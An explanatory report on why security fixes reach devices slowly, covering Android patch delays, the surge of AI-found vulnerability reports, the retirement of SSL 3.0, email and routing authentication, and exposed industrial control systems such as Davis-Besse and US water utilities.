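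Thomas, Beresford and Rice (2015), in *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem*, collected data from 20,400 devices through a research app that owners had installed. They compared each device's Android version with a list of 11 critical vulnerabilities that affected Android regardless of the phone's manufacturer. Between July 2011 and July 2015, an average of 87.7% of devices were exposed to at least one of them. This figure excludes devices that might have received a fix without a change of version number. Devices received an average of only 1.26 updates a year. Exposed devices were not necessarily attacked. The researchers thought their data overstated the use of newer versions, so the true share of exposed devices was probably higher.

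They also gave each maker a score out of 10:

score = 4f + 3u + 6/(1 + e^m)

Here f is the share of the maker's devices free of the known critical vulnerabilities, u is the share running the newest version it had shipped, and m is the average number of known vulnerabilities it had not fixed on any device. LG had the best score among the manufacturers, 3.97. Samsung scored 2.75, and the Bangladeshi company Walton scored 0.27.

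Google's Nexus phones inherited the same flaws as other Android phones, but Google wrote the updates for Nexus phones and sent them directly to their owners. Nexus devices scored 5.17 and the rest 2.70. On average, 39% of Nexus devices were free of critical vulnerabilities, compared with 10% of the others. Yet m was almost the same for the two groups, at 0.56 and 0.53, which means that fixes for most of the flaws existed on at least some non-Nexus phones but had not reached most of the others. Part of the difference may be because Nexus buyers were more willing to install updates.

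However, Thomas and colleagues found evidence against blaming the owners. A new version reached half the devices of a particular model within 30 days of appearing on that model, but took 350 days to reach half of all Android devices. They concluded that the manufacturers were the main bottleneck, ahead of Google, the operators and the users. Google also added to the delay, as a new Linux release took an average of 137 days to appear in an Android version, and a new OpenSSL release took 120 days.

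### Project Treble and Android in 2026

Google tried to get security fixes to Android phones faster by adding a standard interface inside the phone. Project Treble, which arrived with Android 8.0 in 2017, separated the general part of Android from the software that chip companies and phone makers write for particular hardware. A phone maker could then update the general part without waiting for new software from its chip supplier.

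*TREBLE* (2024), which presents the design, describes installing the same Android system file on three different kinds of phone. It also reports that seven manufacturers demonstrated a preview of Android 9 on existing phones on 8 May 2018, two months after Google released the first preview. This shows that quick updates had become technically possible, but not how soon customers received them, and it concerns new Android versions rather than security fixes.

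Treble also did not help phones that never received Android 8. According to *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021), 42.1% of Android users in May 2019 had version 5.0 or earlier, which left around a billion devices without security updates.

Google has also published monthly security bulletins with patches since August 2015, and in 2018 its agreements with manufacturers began to require security updates every 90 days, as *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)* explains. Its Mainline programme updates some system components through the Play Store, so the phone's maker does not have to act.

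A fix to the Linux kernel still takes a long route to Android phones. Linux developers publish the fix, Google merges it into its Android kernel, and Google then adds selected fixes to separate copies of that kernel, called release branches. Each phone model uses one of these branches, and owners get the fix when the manufacturer includes it in the phone's firmware. Google now builds one standard kernel for all manufacturers, who keep their hardware drivers in separate modules.

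In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) followed 17 Linux flaws that could let an ordinary app take full control of an Android phone. Fixes that reached Google's release branches took a median of 21.5 days. When they included branches that still lacked the fix, the median was at least 71.4 days. They also checked Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10. In eight cases, Google had fixed a flaw that affected one of the phones, and the fix arrived a median of 181 days after Linux developers published it. Nine other cases were still open after a median of 154 days.

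Shehada and Qian trace much of the delay on these phones to the release branches. A phone can receive regular kernel updates within its branch and still miss a fix that Google has already put in another branch. For one flaw, a fixed branch was available on 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 was still on an older one on 15 September, after three firmware releases. In four of the eight fixed cases, the phone got the fix only because Google moved the phone to a different branch. A long chain of separate companies cannot explain the delay, because Google both makes these phones and maintains Android.

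Eight cases are too few for a precise estimate. The researchers also chose flaws that their AI agents had turned into working attacks, which matter most for safety but are not typical of all kernel bugs. The study did not measure phones from other manufacturers.

Some earlier research suggested that delivery was a smaller problem than this. *Predicting Likely-Vulnerable Code Changes* (2024) found that Android's developers took longer to fix a vulnerability than manufacturers took to deliver the update, and recommended more work on fixing. The delivery figures it relied on were mostly measured from Google's security bulletin, which leaves out any earlier wait. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) had already found that fixes by Linux developers or the chip company Qualcomm took considerable time to appear in the bulletins. Only 3 of Shehada and Qian's 17 flaws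 had appeared in a bulletin by September 2026, so measuring from the bulletins would have missed the other 14.

### Whether the standard or the supply chain sets the delay

In these cases, most of the delay came from the supply chain. Servers affected by Heartbleed followed the same TLS standard as unaffected ones, and how quickly a machine became safe depended on who ran it. Nexus phones and other Android phones shared the same code but had very different patching records. Schryen's comparison of open and closed packages also found that patching depended mainly on the vendor's policy.

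The Pixel results show that the number of companies is only part of the explanation. Someone has to add the fix to each separately maintained version of the code, and one company can maintain many versions. Fewer versions would probably help even if the number of companies stayed the same.

A standard interface can remove a step between a security fix and the devices that need it. Treble, for example, let phone makers release updates without waiting for their chip suppliers, but the phone makers still had to release them. Mainline goes further by letting Google send out fixes without the phone maker, and silent updates don't require the owner to do anything. The drawback is that one company gets more control over other people's devices, much like the power browser makers have over certificate authorities.

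A buyer choosing between an open and a closed product therefore learns more from the supplier's record of delivering updates than from whether the product follows an open standard. Thomas and colleagues designed their scores to give buyers this information, because manufacturers knew which phones would get updates and customers did not.

### The backlog of AI-found flaws

AI has removed much of the labour that used to limit the number of vulnerability reports. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 public vulnerability records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025.

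The maintainers of curl, an open-source data transfer program with billions of installations, at first received AI-generated reports that described nonexistent functions and crashes that had not happened. About 5% of curl's reports in 2025 proved valid. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, stopped paying rewards for reports on 1 February 2026. Good reports then began to arrive in large numbers. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he said that each report takes hours or days to assess and rarely includes a fix, but that fixing a flaw is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed it. Several people often send the same finding because they use the same tools.

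Other projects have similar trouble. Poireault (2026) reported in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that OpenSSL's security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to about 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of duplicate reports. In a pilot described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), GitHub and Microsoft checked thousands of raw AI findings themselves and sent only 99 reports to six projects.

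Lbath and colleagues compared how many reports ended in a fix under different programmes. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot are automated testing services that predate AI language models, Project Zero is a Google research team, and Big Sleep is Google's AI agent.

| Programme | How the owner gets reports | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | As part of its own testing | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
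| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected individually | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, to October 2026 | Selected individually | 87 | 94% |
| syzbot, 2019–2023 | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

The syzbot result suggests that bulk reporting was already a problem before AI. But the programmes differ in many other ways, including the severity of the flaws and how long maintainers have had to respond, so the table cannot show that the reporting method caused the difference.

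The two Anthropic rows come from the company's public ledger of flaws its AI models have found. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 629 (about 12%) of the 5,087 flaws the company had reported to them in these two ways.

The usual statistics can easily miss this backlog. The Zero Day Initiative's steady median of 96 to 119 days covers only flaws that companies fixed, so it leaves out reports that nobody acts on. Large companies that scan their own code are in a better position, and three of them have shipped many times more fixes than before.

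### Fixes that exist but do not arrive

Maintainers can also fix a flaw in the main copy of their code, where development continues, but never copy the fix into the latest release, which is the version people use. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, calls this a backport gap. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he said his scans had found thousands of cases, including serious flaws in well-known projects. The maintainers generally knew they were fixing a security problem, and often cited the security advisory in the public record of the change. Copying fixes into releases is mostly manual work, and small projects tend to neglect it. The same problem occurred inside a large company with the Pixel phones.

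An unfinished fix like this is more dangerous if attackers can use AI to study the public correction. Lbath and colleagues report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview wrote working attacks on browser engines within hours of seeing public fixes. Restricting access to such models gives only limited protection. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model released in August 2026, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information public at the time of each release.

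It is less clear whether real attacks have sped up. Among flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median time to listing has stayed between 2 and 5 days since 2022. The security company Mandiant, which measured from the patch, found that the average time to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 5 days in 2023. For 2025 it estimated minus 7 days, meaning that, on average, the first attack came a week before the patch. Most of that fall happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

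On 20 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language for websites, warned of two critical flaws that could let an attacker take full control of a server. They told users to prepare for an update, which they released the next day. Nearly 70% of websites needed it, according to Krebs (2026) in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, and every version from the past decade had at least one of the two flaws. Owners took hundreds of sites offline, including government sites in Europe, as Greig (2026) reported in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*.

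Three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the embargo ended. OpenAI was among those who helped find the flaws, according to Combs (2026) in *PHP security issues*. A few volunteers maintain the language, according to Quintin (2026) in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, but they had a fix ready within a day of their public warning. Most of the remaining delay depended on how quickly the owners of millions of websites updated. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many of those sites, helped some of them by filtering out attacks until they could update.

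PHP no longer provides fixes for version 8.1 or older, so owners of sites on those versions had to move to a newer one, which may break other parts of the site. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a survey of 308 people who work on software security. Their most common reason for postponing a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), ahead of lack of time (22%). Of the teams with a dedicated role or group for AI threats, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of the others. Teams with such a role probably have more staff for updates too, so the role itself may explain only part of the difference.

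## How a flaw in the standard itself gets corrected

A flaw in a specification is harder to correct than a flaw in one software library. Every product that follows the specification has the flaw, and no maker can remove it alone, because its product still has to communicate with everyone else's. Heartbleed was easier to correct because the mistake was in OpenSSL's library, where one fix from its developers could correct it.

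POODLE, which Google researchers disclosed in October 2014, was a flaw in the standard for SSL 3.0, a 1996 predecessor of TLS. If a browser and server both accepted SSL 3.0, an attacker on the network between them could steal secrets such as the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Barnes, Thomson and colleagues (2015) explain in *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* that the IETF could not repair the protocol because it had no room for extensions, the optional additions to the opening messages that TLS had used to fix such flaws. They tell makers to stop using SSL 3.0 altogether.

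The two flaws became public within about six months of each other, but *Coming of Age* (Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues, 2018) reported that in May 2018 only 0.32% of servers were still vulnerable to Heartbleed, while just under 25% still accepted SSL 3.0.

### The upgrade coordination problem

Two computers can use a new version of a protocol only if both support it. Suppose a system communicates with 1,000 others, and 100 of them support only the old, flawed version. The system can refuse that version and lose those 100 connections, or accept it and keep them, though they will be weak.

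The other 900 connections may be at risk too, because an attacker who interferes with the opening messages can make two upgraded systems use the old version if both still accept it. The number of connections at risk therefore depends on how many upgraded systems still accept the old version.

| The system's choice | What the 900 upgraded correspondents do | Connections lost | Connections at risk |
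|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the old version | Either | 100 | 0 |
| Accept it | All still accept it | 0 | 1,000 |
| Accept it | Half have dropped it | 0 | 550 |

The 100 that have not upgraded have little reason to do so while everyone still accepts their connections. The first company to refuse them can lose users to companies that still accept them. If one browser cannot open a bank's website, the bank's customers can switch to another browser, but if all the main browsers refuse at once, the bank has to upgrade.

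Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, describes this fear of losing customers and suggests that an independent organisation can help by getting competitors to move at the same time. The Internet Society did this for World IPv6 Launch, a coordinated move to a newer system of internet addresses. Thaler considers a "flag day", on which everybody switches, impractical at the scale of the internet. Running both versions side by side is easier to start, but the old one may spread further in the meantime. Makers of AI agents face the same choice whenever a new version of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, is incompatible with the old one.

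A technical measure can reduce the risk during the overlap. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) recommended that a browser add a marker whenever it retries a failed connection with an older version. The marker shows that the browser supports a newer version, so an upgraded server refuses the connection. In the example, this would protect the 900 connections without cutting off the other 100. But it works only if both the browser and the server have been upgraded to support the marker.

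### SSL 3.0 and the browser makers

TLS 1.0 replaced SSL 3.0 in January 1999, but browsers kept supporting SSL 3.0 for almost 16 more years, partly because of faulty servers. A server that supports only an older version should reply with that version, but some servers failed instead, so browsers retried with older and older versions until one worked.

By 2014 hardly anyone needed SSL 3.0. According to Mozilla (2014), Firefox used it for about 0.3% of encrypted connections, and about 0.42% of the million most popular domains depended on it in some way. Mozilla planned the removal with other browser makers and announced on 14 October that Firefox would disable the protocol in a version due six weeks later. *An update on SSLv3 in Chrome* (Langley, 2014) gave a similar timetable for Chrome, which would first show a warning badge on affected sites. By April 2015 Chrome, Firefox and Internet Explorer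 11 had disabled SSL 3.0.

A customer of Bank Hapoalim, in Israel, responded to the Chrome announcement by saying that the bank's login page supported only SSL 3.0 and that complaining had not helped. Langley answered that this was why support for SSL 3.0 had lasted so long. A bank would find it much harder to ignore all the main browsers dropping the protocol than to ignore one customer's complaint.

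The browser makers finished a move away from SSL 3.0 that was already nearly complete. In the connections recorded by Kotzias and colleagues, SSL 3.0 traffic had dropped before POODLE became public. The same companies moved much more slowly when more sites depended on the flawed version. In September 2011 researchers disclosed BEAST, an attack on TLS 1.0 and earlier versions. Few sites supported anything newer, so browser makers worked around the flaw. TLS 1.0 carried nearly all the recorded connections in January 2012, and its share took six years to fall to 2.8%. Dominant makers can quickly end the last few percent of a version's use, but they are reluctant to refuse a version that most sites need.

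Servers dropped SSL 3.0 much more slowly than browsers did. Support fell from 98% of sites to about half in the initial reaction to POODLE, according to SecurityWeek, and then declined slowly. *Changes in SSL and TLS support in 2024* (Kopriva, 2024) still found it on about 1.43% of web servers. That is less serious than it looks, because an attacker also needs a browser or other program that accepts SSL 3.0.

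### Email without a check on the sender

The 1982 standard for sending email, SMTP, lets the sending computer state any return address and gives the receiver no way to check it. The IETF's 2001 revision warned that even casual users could forge a sender. It did not close the gap, because a mandatory check would have cut off every mail system that lacked one. Engineers instead added three optional standards over the following years:

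- SPF (2006) lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM (2007) lets the sending server sign each message, using a key that the domain's owner publishes.
- DMARC (2015) ties these checks to the address that the reader sees. The owner also publishes a policy telling receivers to do nothing about messages that fail, to quarantine them or to reject them.

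Publishing these records protects a domain owner only if receivers check them, and a receiver who rejects all unauthenticated mail loses messages that people want. Adoption was therefore slow. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) cites earlier surveys that found SPF records at 47% and 54.1% of the million most popular domains.

A deadline worked much better. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt all three standards within a year, with DMARC at its strictest setting. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that the share of agency domains using DMARC rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months. But a government can give such orders to its own agencies far more easily than to everyone who sends email.

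Large mailbox providers had more reach. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced rules for bulk senders, to take effect in February 2024. Google applied them to domains that send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. It introduced penalties in stages, beginning with temporary errors that gave senders time to comply, and said it would not enforce the DMARC requirement before June 2024. In November 2025 it stepped up enforcement, including permanent rejections, according to its guidelines as quoted by DMARCguard.

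AutoSPF's *Google & Yahoo's Bulk Sender Mandate* reports that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65% drop. The companies that repeat this figure sell email authentication services, but it comes from Google, which can count the messages directly. Google has an interest in the mandate looking successful, though a counting error is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

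Google requires a DMARC record but accepts the setting that tells receivers to do nothing about forged mail. AutoSPF cites a finding that 63% of senders with a record were using that setting in the second quarter of 2025. These senders can see reports of forged mail but have not asked anyone to block it. The American order required agencies to move on to the setting that tells receivers to reject it, so the two policies differed in their requirements as well as in who had to comply.

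### Routes that anyone can announce

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which dates from 1989, to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. BGP has no built-in way to check these announcements, so a network can announce addresses that belong to someone else and receive their traffic. In April 1997 a small American provider did this by mistake and disrupted much of the internet.

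The main remedy is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), whose deployment began in 2009. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record naming the network that may announce it. Other networks then compare announcements with these records and reject any that conflict. Announcements with no record still pass, because rejecting them would cut off every address holder who has not published one.

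The first step has gone well. The share of IPv4 routes that match a valid record rose from 14.39% in 2019 to 51.14% in 2025, according to LACNIC, the address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that it had reached 60.3% by February 2026. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that China's national registry began publishing records for the country's big carriers in April 2026 and raised coverage from 4% to 81% by late July.

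Rejecting bad routes has gone less well. APNIC found that only 26.6% of its measurement points were behind networks that filter. It attributes the gap to a difference in risk. Publishing a record is easy and rarely causes trouble, while a network that filters may drop legitimate traffic because of someone else's mistake. Li reports in *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* that thousands of routes remain invalid, often because a company has leased its addresses to another or because of the way it buys its connection. The network that filters takes on the risk of dropping such traffic, while most of the benefit goes to the holders of the addresses.

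Large carriers can make up for some of this because so much traffic passes through them. Kentik found that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet, since many major networks reject them. *Beyond the Next Hop* (2026) tracked 438 address blocks as Angola Cables, an international carrier, appeared to tighten its filtering. The number of invalid routes visible through the carrier fell from about 200 to about 60 in a day, and later to between 4 and 20. Some traffic was still misrouted, probably in part because other networks along the way had not filtered out invalid routes.

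*ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) estimated that action by only ten organisations could raise global coverage by 7% for IPv4 and 19% for IPv6, the newer addressing system. But central control can spread errors as well as fixes. According to Kentik, a mistake in a record for North Korea's few routes took the country's internet offline.

Even full adoption of these two steps would leave a gap, because the records cover only the network at the start of a route. In August 2022 an attacker diverted traffic from a cryptocurrency service with an announcement that passed the check, and stole about $235,000. A newer kind of record covers more of the path, but Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) reports that only 2.54% of networks had one in July 2026. BGPsec, a more thorough standard from 2017, is almost unused because it takes too many resources to run.

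### Correction by a few powerful companies

The table measures each delay from an early public sign of the weakness. Choosing that sign is partly a matter of judgement, especially for email and routing, where engineers probably understood the problem earlier.

| Standard | Public sign of the weakness | Fix available | State of enforcement | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 3.0 | Disclosure of POODLE, 2014 | 1999 | Main browsers had disabled it by April 2015 | Less than 1 |
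| Email (SMTP) | Warning in the revised standard, 2001 | 2006 to 2015 | Large mailbox providers began enforcement in 2024 | 23, and still partial |
| Routing (BGP) | Large accidental disruption, 1997 | 2011 | About a quarter of measured points were behind filtering networks in 2026 | 29 so far |

SSL 3.0's delay is about 11 years if the count starts in 2004, when Möller, one of the researchers behind POODLE, published a note on related weaknesses in the same encryption method. That is still shorter than the other delays. SSL 3.0 was also the easiest to remove, because nearly every site already had a replacement.

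Flaws were corrected faster when a few organisations that controlled much of the traffic set a deadline and penalised anyone who missed it. Browser makers could cut off a website, and Google could reject a company's mail. No organisation has comparable power over all the networks that use BGP, although the largest carriers come closest. Large companies can also spread a new version quickly without penalising anyone. *The Era of TLS 1.3* (2019) found that TLS 1.3 was spreading faster than any earlier version, mostly because Google, Facebook and Cloudflare had adopted it. Cloudflare alone accounted for 60% of the popular domains that supported it.

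Open standards are meant to let many companies compete, but a market divided among many small companies has nobody who can force a correction. Companies powerful enough to force one can also impose rules that suit them, and the smallest operators often pay for the change. Government deadlines and independent coordinators such as the Internet Society can provide some of the same speed with less dependence on a dominant company, though there is less evidence for them.

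The owner of a proprietary system has a simpler task in principle, because it can order every product to change and no rival can win its customers by continuing to accept the old version. But it may decide that the change is not worth the money. In February 2015, a participant in the Chrome discussion wrote that the maker of a closed device was very unlikely to update it for newer browsers, because the device was stable and the maker saw no commercial benefit. The maker's previous two updates had been about three years apart. The participant wanted Chrome to keep an option for SSL 3.0 for ten years, but Google had promised about six months.

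That is one customer's account of one supplier, but the incentive it describes is common. The open standard did leave the customer a possible workaround. Langley had advised another participant with similar equipment to put a server in front of it that would use SSL 3.0 with the old device and a modern version of the protocol with the browser. Anyone can build such a server because the specifications of both versions are public. If the device had used a secret protocol, the customer would have needed the maker's help or had to reverse-engineer it.

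## What happens when isolated systems adopt common technology

Power plants, waterworks and factories run on control systems. Sensors measure pressure, temperature or flow, small rugged computers called controllers respond by opening valves and starting motors, and operators watch the results on screens. For decades, a plant typically bought the whole system from one maker, which used its own hardware, software and interfaces, and the plant kept the system separate from other networks.

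*Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2004), a report to Congress by the US General Accounting Office, describes how owners were moving from isolated systems to Microsoft Windows, Unix-like operating systems and the internet's protocols because these were cheaper and performed better. Connecting the plant to the office network also gave managers up-to-date production figures and let engineers monitor and adjust equipment from elsewhere.

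Published industrial protocols gave buyers a choice of supplier. Modbus, which the American company Modicon introduced in 1979, lets one device read and change values in another's memory. It first ran over serial cables and later over ordinary computer networks. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) describes other examples, such as BACnet, which connects heating, lighting and security equipment from different manufacturers. The move to published protocols was only partial, since Siemens, Omron and Mitsubishi controllers still use proprietary ones.

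GAO named four factors that had raised the risk of attacks on control systems:

- owners were adopting standardised technologies with known vulnerabilities
- they were connecting control systems to other networks
- they were leaving insecure remote connections, such as modems for maintenance
- technical information about control systems was widely available

Only part of this list concerns open standards. GAO grouped Windows, a proprietary product, with the internet's protocols because attackers knew the flaws of both and could easily get tools to exploit them. Published standards appear more directly in the fourth factor, where GAO counted technical standards for connecting control equipment among the documents that could help an attacker. The second and third factors would have raised the risk even if every interface had stayed secret. GAO did not estimate how much each factor contributed.

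The change also made patching harder, so plants took on the well-known flaws of common software without the usual means of fixing them. Makers customised the standard operating systems, so an ordinary Windows patch might not work or might require stopping a process that had to run continuously. Support contracts often required the maker's approval before the owner installed a patch, and many makers insisted on being the only source of patches.

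### Slammer at Davis-Besse

Slammer was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help. It used a flaw in SQL Server, Microsoft's database software, that let it take over any unpatched server it could reach. Microsoft had released a patch on 10 July 2002, more than six months before Slammer reached the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio on 25 January 2003.

In a notice to plant operators, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2003) described how Slammer reached the plant's network. That network was linked to the owner's corporate network, and a firewall, which filters traffic between networks, would have kept Slammer out of both. But a consultant who supplied software to the company had a leased line that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. Slammer infected the consultant's server and spread over the leased line to the corporate network,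 then to the plant's, where it generated so much traffic that the computers could no longer communicate.

By 4:50 p.m. operators had lost the Safety Parameter Display System, which shows the readings they would need most in an emergency. It was down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, which was down for 6 hours and 9 minutes.

There was no accident, for several reasons. The owner had shut down the reactor in February 2002, after workers found a hole in the steel cap over the reactor vessel. CBS News reported that operators use the two lost systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, but that the NRC did not class them as safety equipment. The plant's control and protection functions kept working. The news service OODA Loop (2003) reported that NRC rules required safety systems to be isolated or able only to send data. The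 display also had an analogue backup that Slammer could not affect, according to a report circulated on the mailing list Information Security News.

If the reactor had been running, the same protections would probably have prevented an accident. But operators would have had less information if another fault had occurred that evening, and the NRC acknowledged that the losses burdened operators.

The NRC had warned plants in February 2002 about outside connections that bypassed network protection. The owner's information technology staff dealt with the warning but did not tell the plant's computer engineers, who also did not know about Microsoft's patch. Slammer exploited a flaw in a proprietary product, which it reached through a connection that bypassed the firewall. No published industrial protocol was involved. Afterwards the owner put a firewall between the corporate and plant networks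 and required staff to document every outside connection.

### Whether the old equipment was safer

GAO wrote that proprietary hardware and protocols had once made control systems hard to understand, and therefore hard to attack. But much of the old equipment also lacked authentication, a check on who is sending a command. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), a survey by the security company Bitsight, notes that older versions of Siemens' proprietary S7 protocol had no built-in authentication. Modbus also lacks authentication.

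When Modbus ran over a cable inside a plant, someone normally had to be on the premises to misuse it. Running it over TCP/IP greatly increased the number of people who could send a command, though it removed no protection from the protocol itself. Isolation had made the lack of authentication tolerable, and obscurity had kept most people from noticing it.

Tests confirm that controllers have little protection once someone can reach them. *ICSLure* (2025) describes a decoy industrial network built to study attackers. When researchers sent Modbus commands to one of its controllers, the controller accepted them and the turbine connected to it failed. GAO had reported a similar result two decades earlier, when researchers at the US Department of Energy's laboratories used tools readily available on the internet to take control of a substation controller and change its settings. These tests don't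 compare open protocols with closed ones.

Real attacks come closer to a comparison. According to Umbelino, an Iran-affiliated group called CyberAv3ngers first broke into controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics, whose protocol is proprietary. The group used default passwords that the owners had never changed, and a secret protocol offers little protection if the password is in the manual. The group later targeted controllers made by Rockwell, an American company.

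Secrecy also offers little protection against insiders. In 2000, a man rejected for a job with an Australian local government used a radio transmitter to interfere with its sewage controls as many as 46 times, releasing about a million litres of raw sewage into rivers and parks. He had previously worked for a company that developed manufacturing software, and GAO noted that many former employees, suppliers and contractors around the world had inside knowledge of control equipment.

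Obscurity probably kept away some attackers, but also the people who would have reported the missing checks. In Anderson's terms, closed equipment slowed testers and attackers alike, and hardly anyone was testing it. When owners connected the equipment to other networks, it had the flaws of a product that outsiders had never examined.

Standards bodies have since published secure versions of almost all the common industrial protocols. Umbelino found that few plants use them. Controllers can stay in service for 20 to 30 years, and the secure version of BACnet requires new hardware. OPC UA, a newer standard, supports encryption and authentication, but scans in 2025 found many servers with these turned off. The same coordination problem delayed the end of SSL 3.0, but industrial equipment is replaced much more slowly, and there is no equivalent of the browser makers to set a deadline.

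### Exposure in 2026

Devices that use industrial protocols reply in recognisable ways, so researchers can count the control equipment reachable from the internet. The counts differ with the method. Rodda and Mavroudis searched a commercial database of scan results for fifteen protocols and found 68,243 devices. Umbelino, also covering fifteen protocols, counted around 180,000 internet addresses a month in 2025, about half of them using Modbus or a building-management protocol. Some of the devices counted are decoys, and a device whose address changes during a month is probably counted more than once.

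*2026 State of the Internet* (2026), by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports about 134,000 computers running exposed industrial control services in early 2026, up from about 129,000 in 2024. Censys' *Identifies over 145,000 exposed Industrial Control Systems (ICS) services worldwide* (2024) gives a higher figure for 2024, but it counts services, and one computer can run several.

Exposure has therefore grown by only about 4% in roughly two years, but it has not fallen despite more than twenty years of warnings. Europe's share of the total, however, dropped from 36.5% to 32%, which implies a fall from about 47,000 computers to about 43,000. Censys thinks new European security rules may have helped, but says its data cannot establish this. Both sides of the Atlantic use the same protocols, so the difference suggests that owners and regulators can reduce exposure without replacing the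 standards.

Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*, reports that more than 80% of the exposed computers also run an ordinary service, such as a web server, so an attacker may not need to understand the industrial protocol. Rodda and Mavroudis found many devices whose replies revealed outdated firmware with critical vulnerabilities that had been public for years. These included both S7 equipment and equipment that used published protocols. The researchers suspected that owners were reluctant to patch because it would interrupt production.

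Outsiders who find these machines often cannot warn their operators. About 70% are on consumer and mobile networks, frequently behind a cellular modem at a pumping station or well, and registration records name the phone company instead of the operator. After Heartbleed, emails to server operators measurably sped up patching, but a similar email about these machines would go to the phone company, which has no authority over the equipment.

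In July 2026 attackers targeted more than 100 American water systems, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. They changed passwords to lock operators out and disconnected the controllers by changing their network addresses, according to Censys. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that some utilities told customers to boil their water and ran their plants by hand. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, attributes the attacks to suspected Iran-linked groups.

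CISA warned that operators, suppliers or installers might have added cellular modems that no inventory recorded. Davis-Besse had the same problem 23 years earlier with a consultant's leased line. According to Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT*, the agency's immediate advice was to take exposed controllers off the internet as soon as possible.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

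Slammer could spread so fast because many servers ran the same product with the same flaw. It reportedly blocked traffic on the control networks of at least five other utilities. Common technology can therefore cause many failures at once, even if it is no more likely to fail than the equipment it replaced.

Suppose 1,000 firms use a product that has a 1% chance each year of a flaw that disables every firm using it. Suppose instead the firms are divided equally among ten independent products, each with the same 1% chance.

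| | One product | Ten independent products |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of firms disabled in a year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that any firm is disabled | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that at least 500 are disabled | 1% | About 1 in 41 million |
| Chance that all 1,000 are disabled | 1% | 1 in 10²⁰ |

The average loss is the same, but with ten products 100 firms fail about once a decade, and with one product all 1,000 fail about once a century. If a firm's loss doesn't depend on how many others fail with it, society has no reason to prefer either. Usually it has reason to prefer ten, because working firms can lend staff and supplies to disabled ones. If the harm rises with the square of the number of firms disabled, the expected harm is 10,000 units a year with one product and about 1,090 with ten.

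All of this assumes that the products fail independently. If half of each product's 1% risk comes from a component that all ten share, the average loss is still about ten firms a year, but the chance of losing all 1,000 is about 0.5%, half what it would be if every firm used the same product.

Uniformity also makes a single infection more dangerous to an organisation. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer supposed that once one computer in a firm is infected, the infection spreads to the rest. If each of y employees has a probability x of letting the infection in, the chance that the whole firm is infected is 1 − (1 − x)^y. For a firm of 5,000 people, that chance reaches 50% when x is only about 1 in 7,200.

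Geer argues in *A Rubicon* that redundancy protects against parts that wear out, but only duplicates the vulnerability when there is a deliberate attacker, so the backup has to work in a different way. Davis-Besse's analogue display and the water utilities' manual controls both did. A second copy of the computerised display on the same network would have failed along with the first. Shared failures can also happen without an attacker, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

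### Whether standards make systems more alike

The best-known argument about software uniformity blamed a lack of published interfaces, though one might expect published interfaces to make products more uniform. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) wrote eight months after Slammer that nearly all personal computers ran Windows and so had the same vulnerabilities. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. They argued that Microsoft kept it that way by tying its programs together through complex, undocumented interfaces, so that customers could not replace one part without replacing them all.

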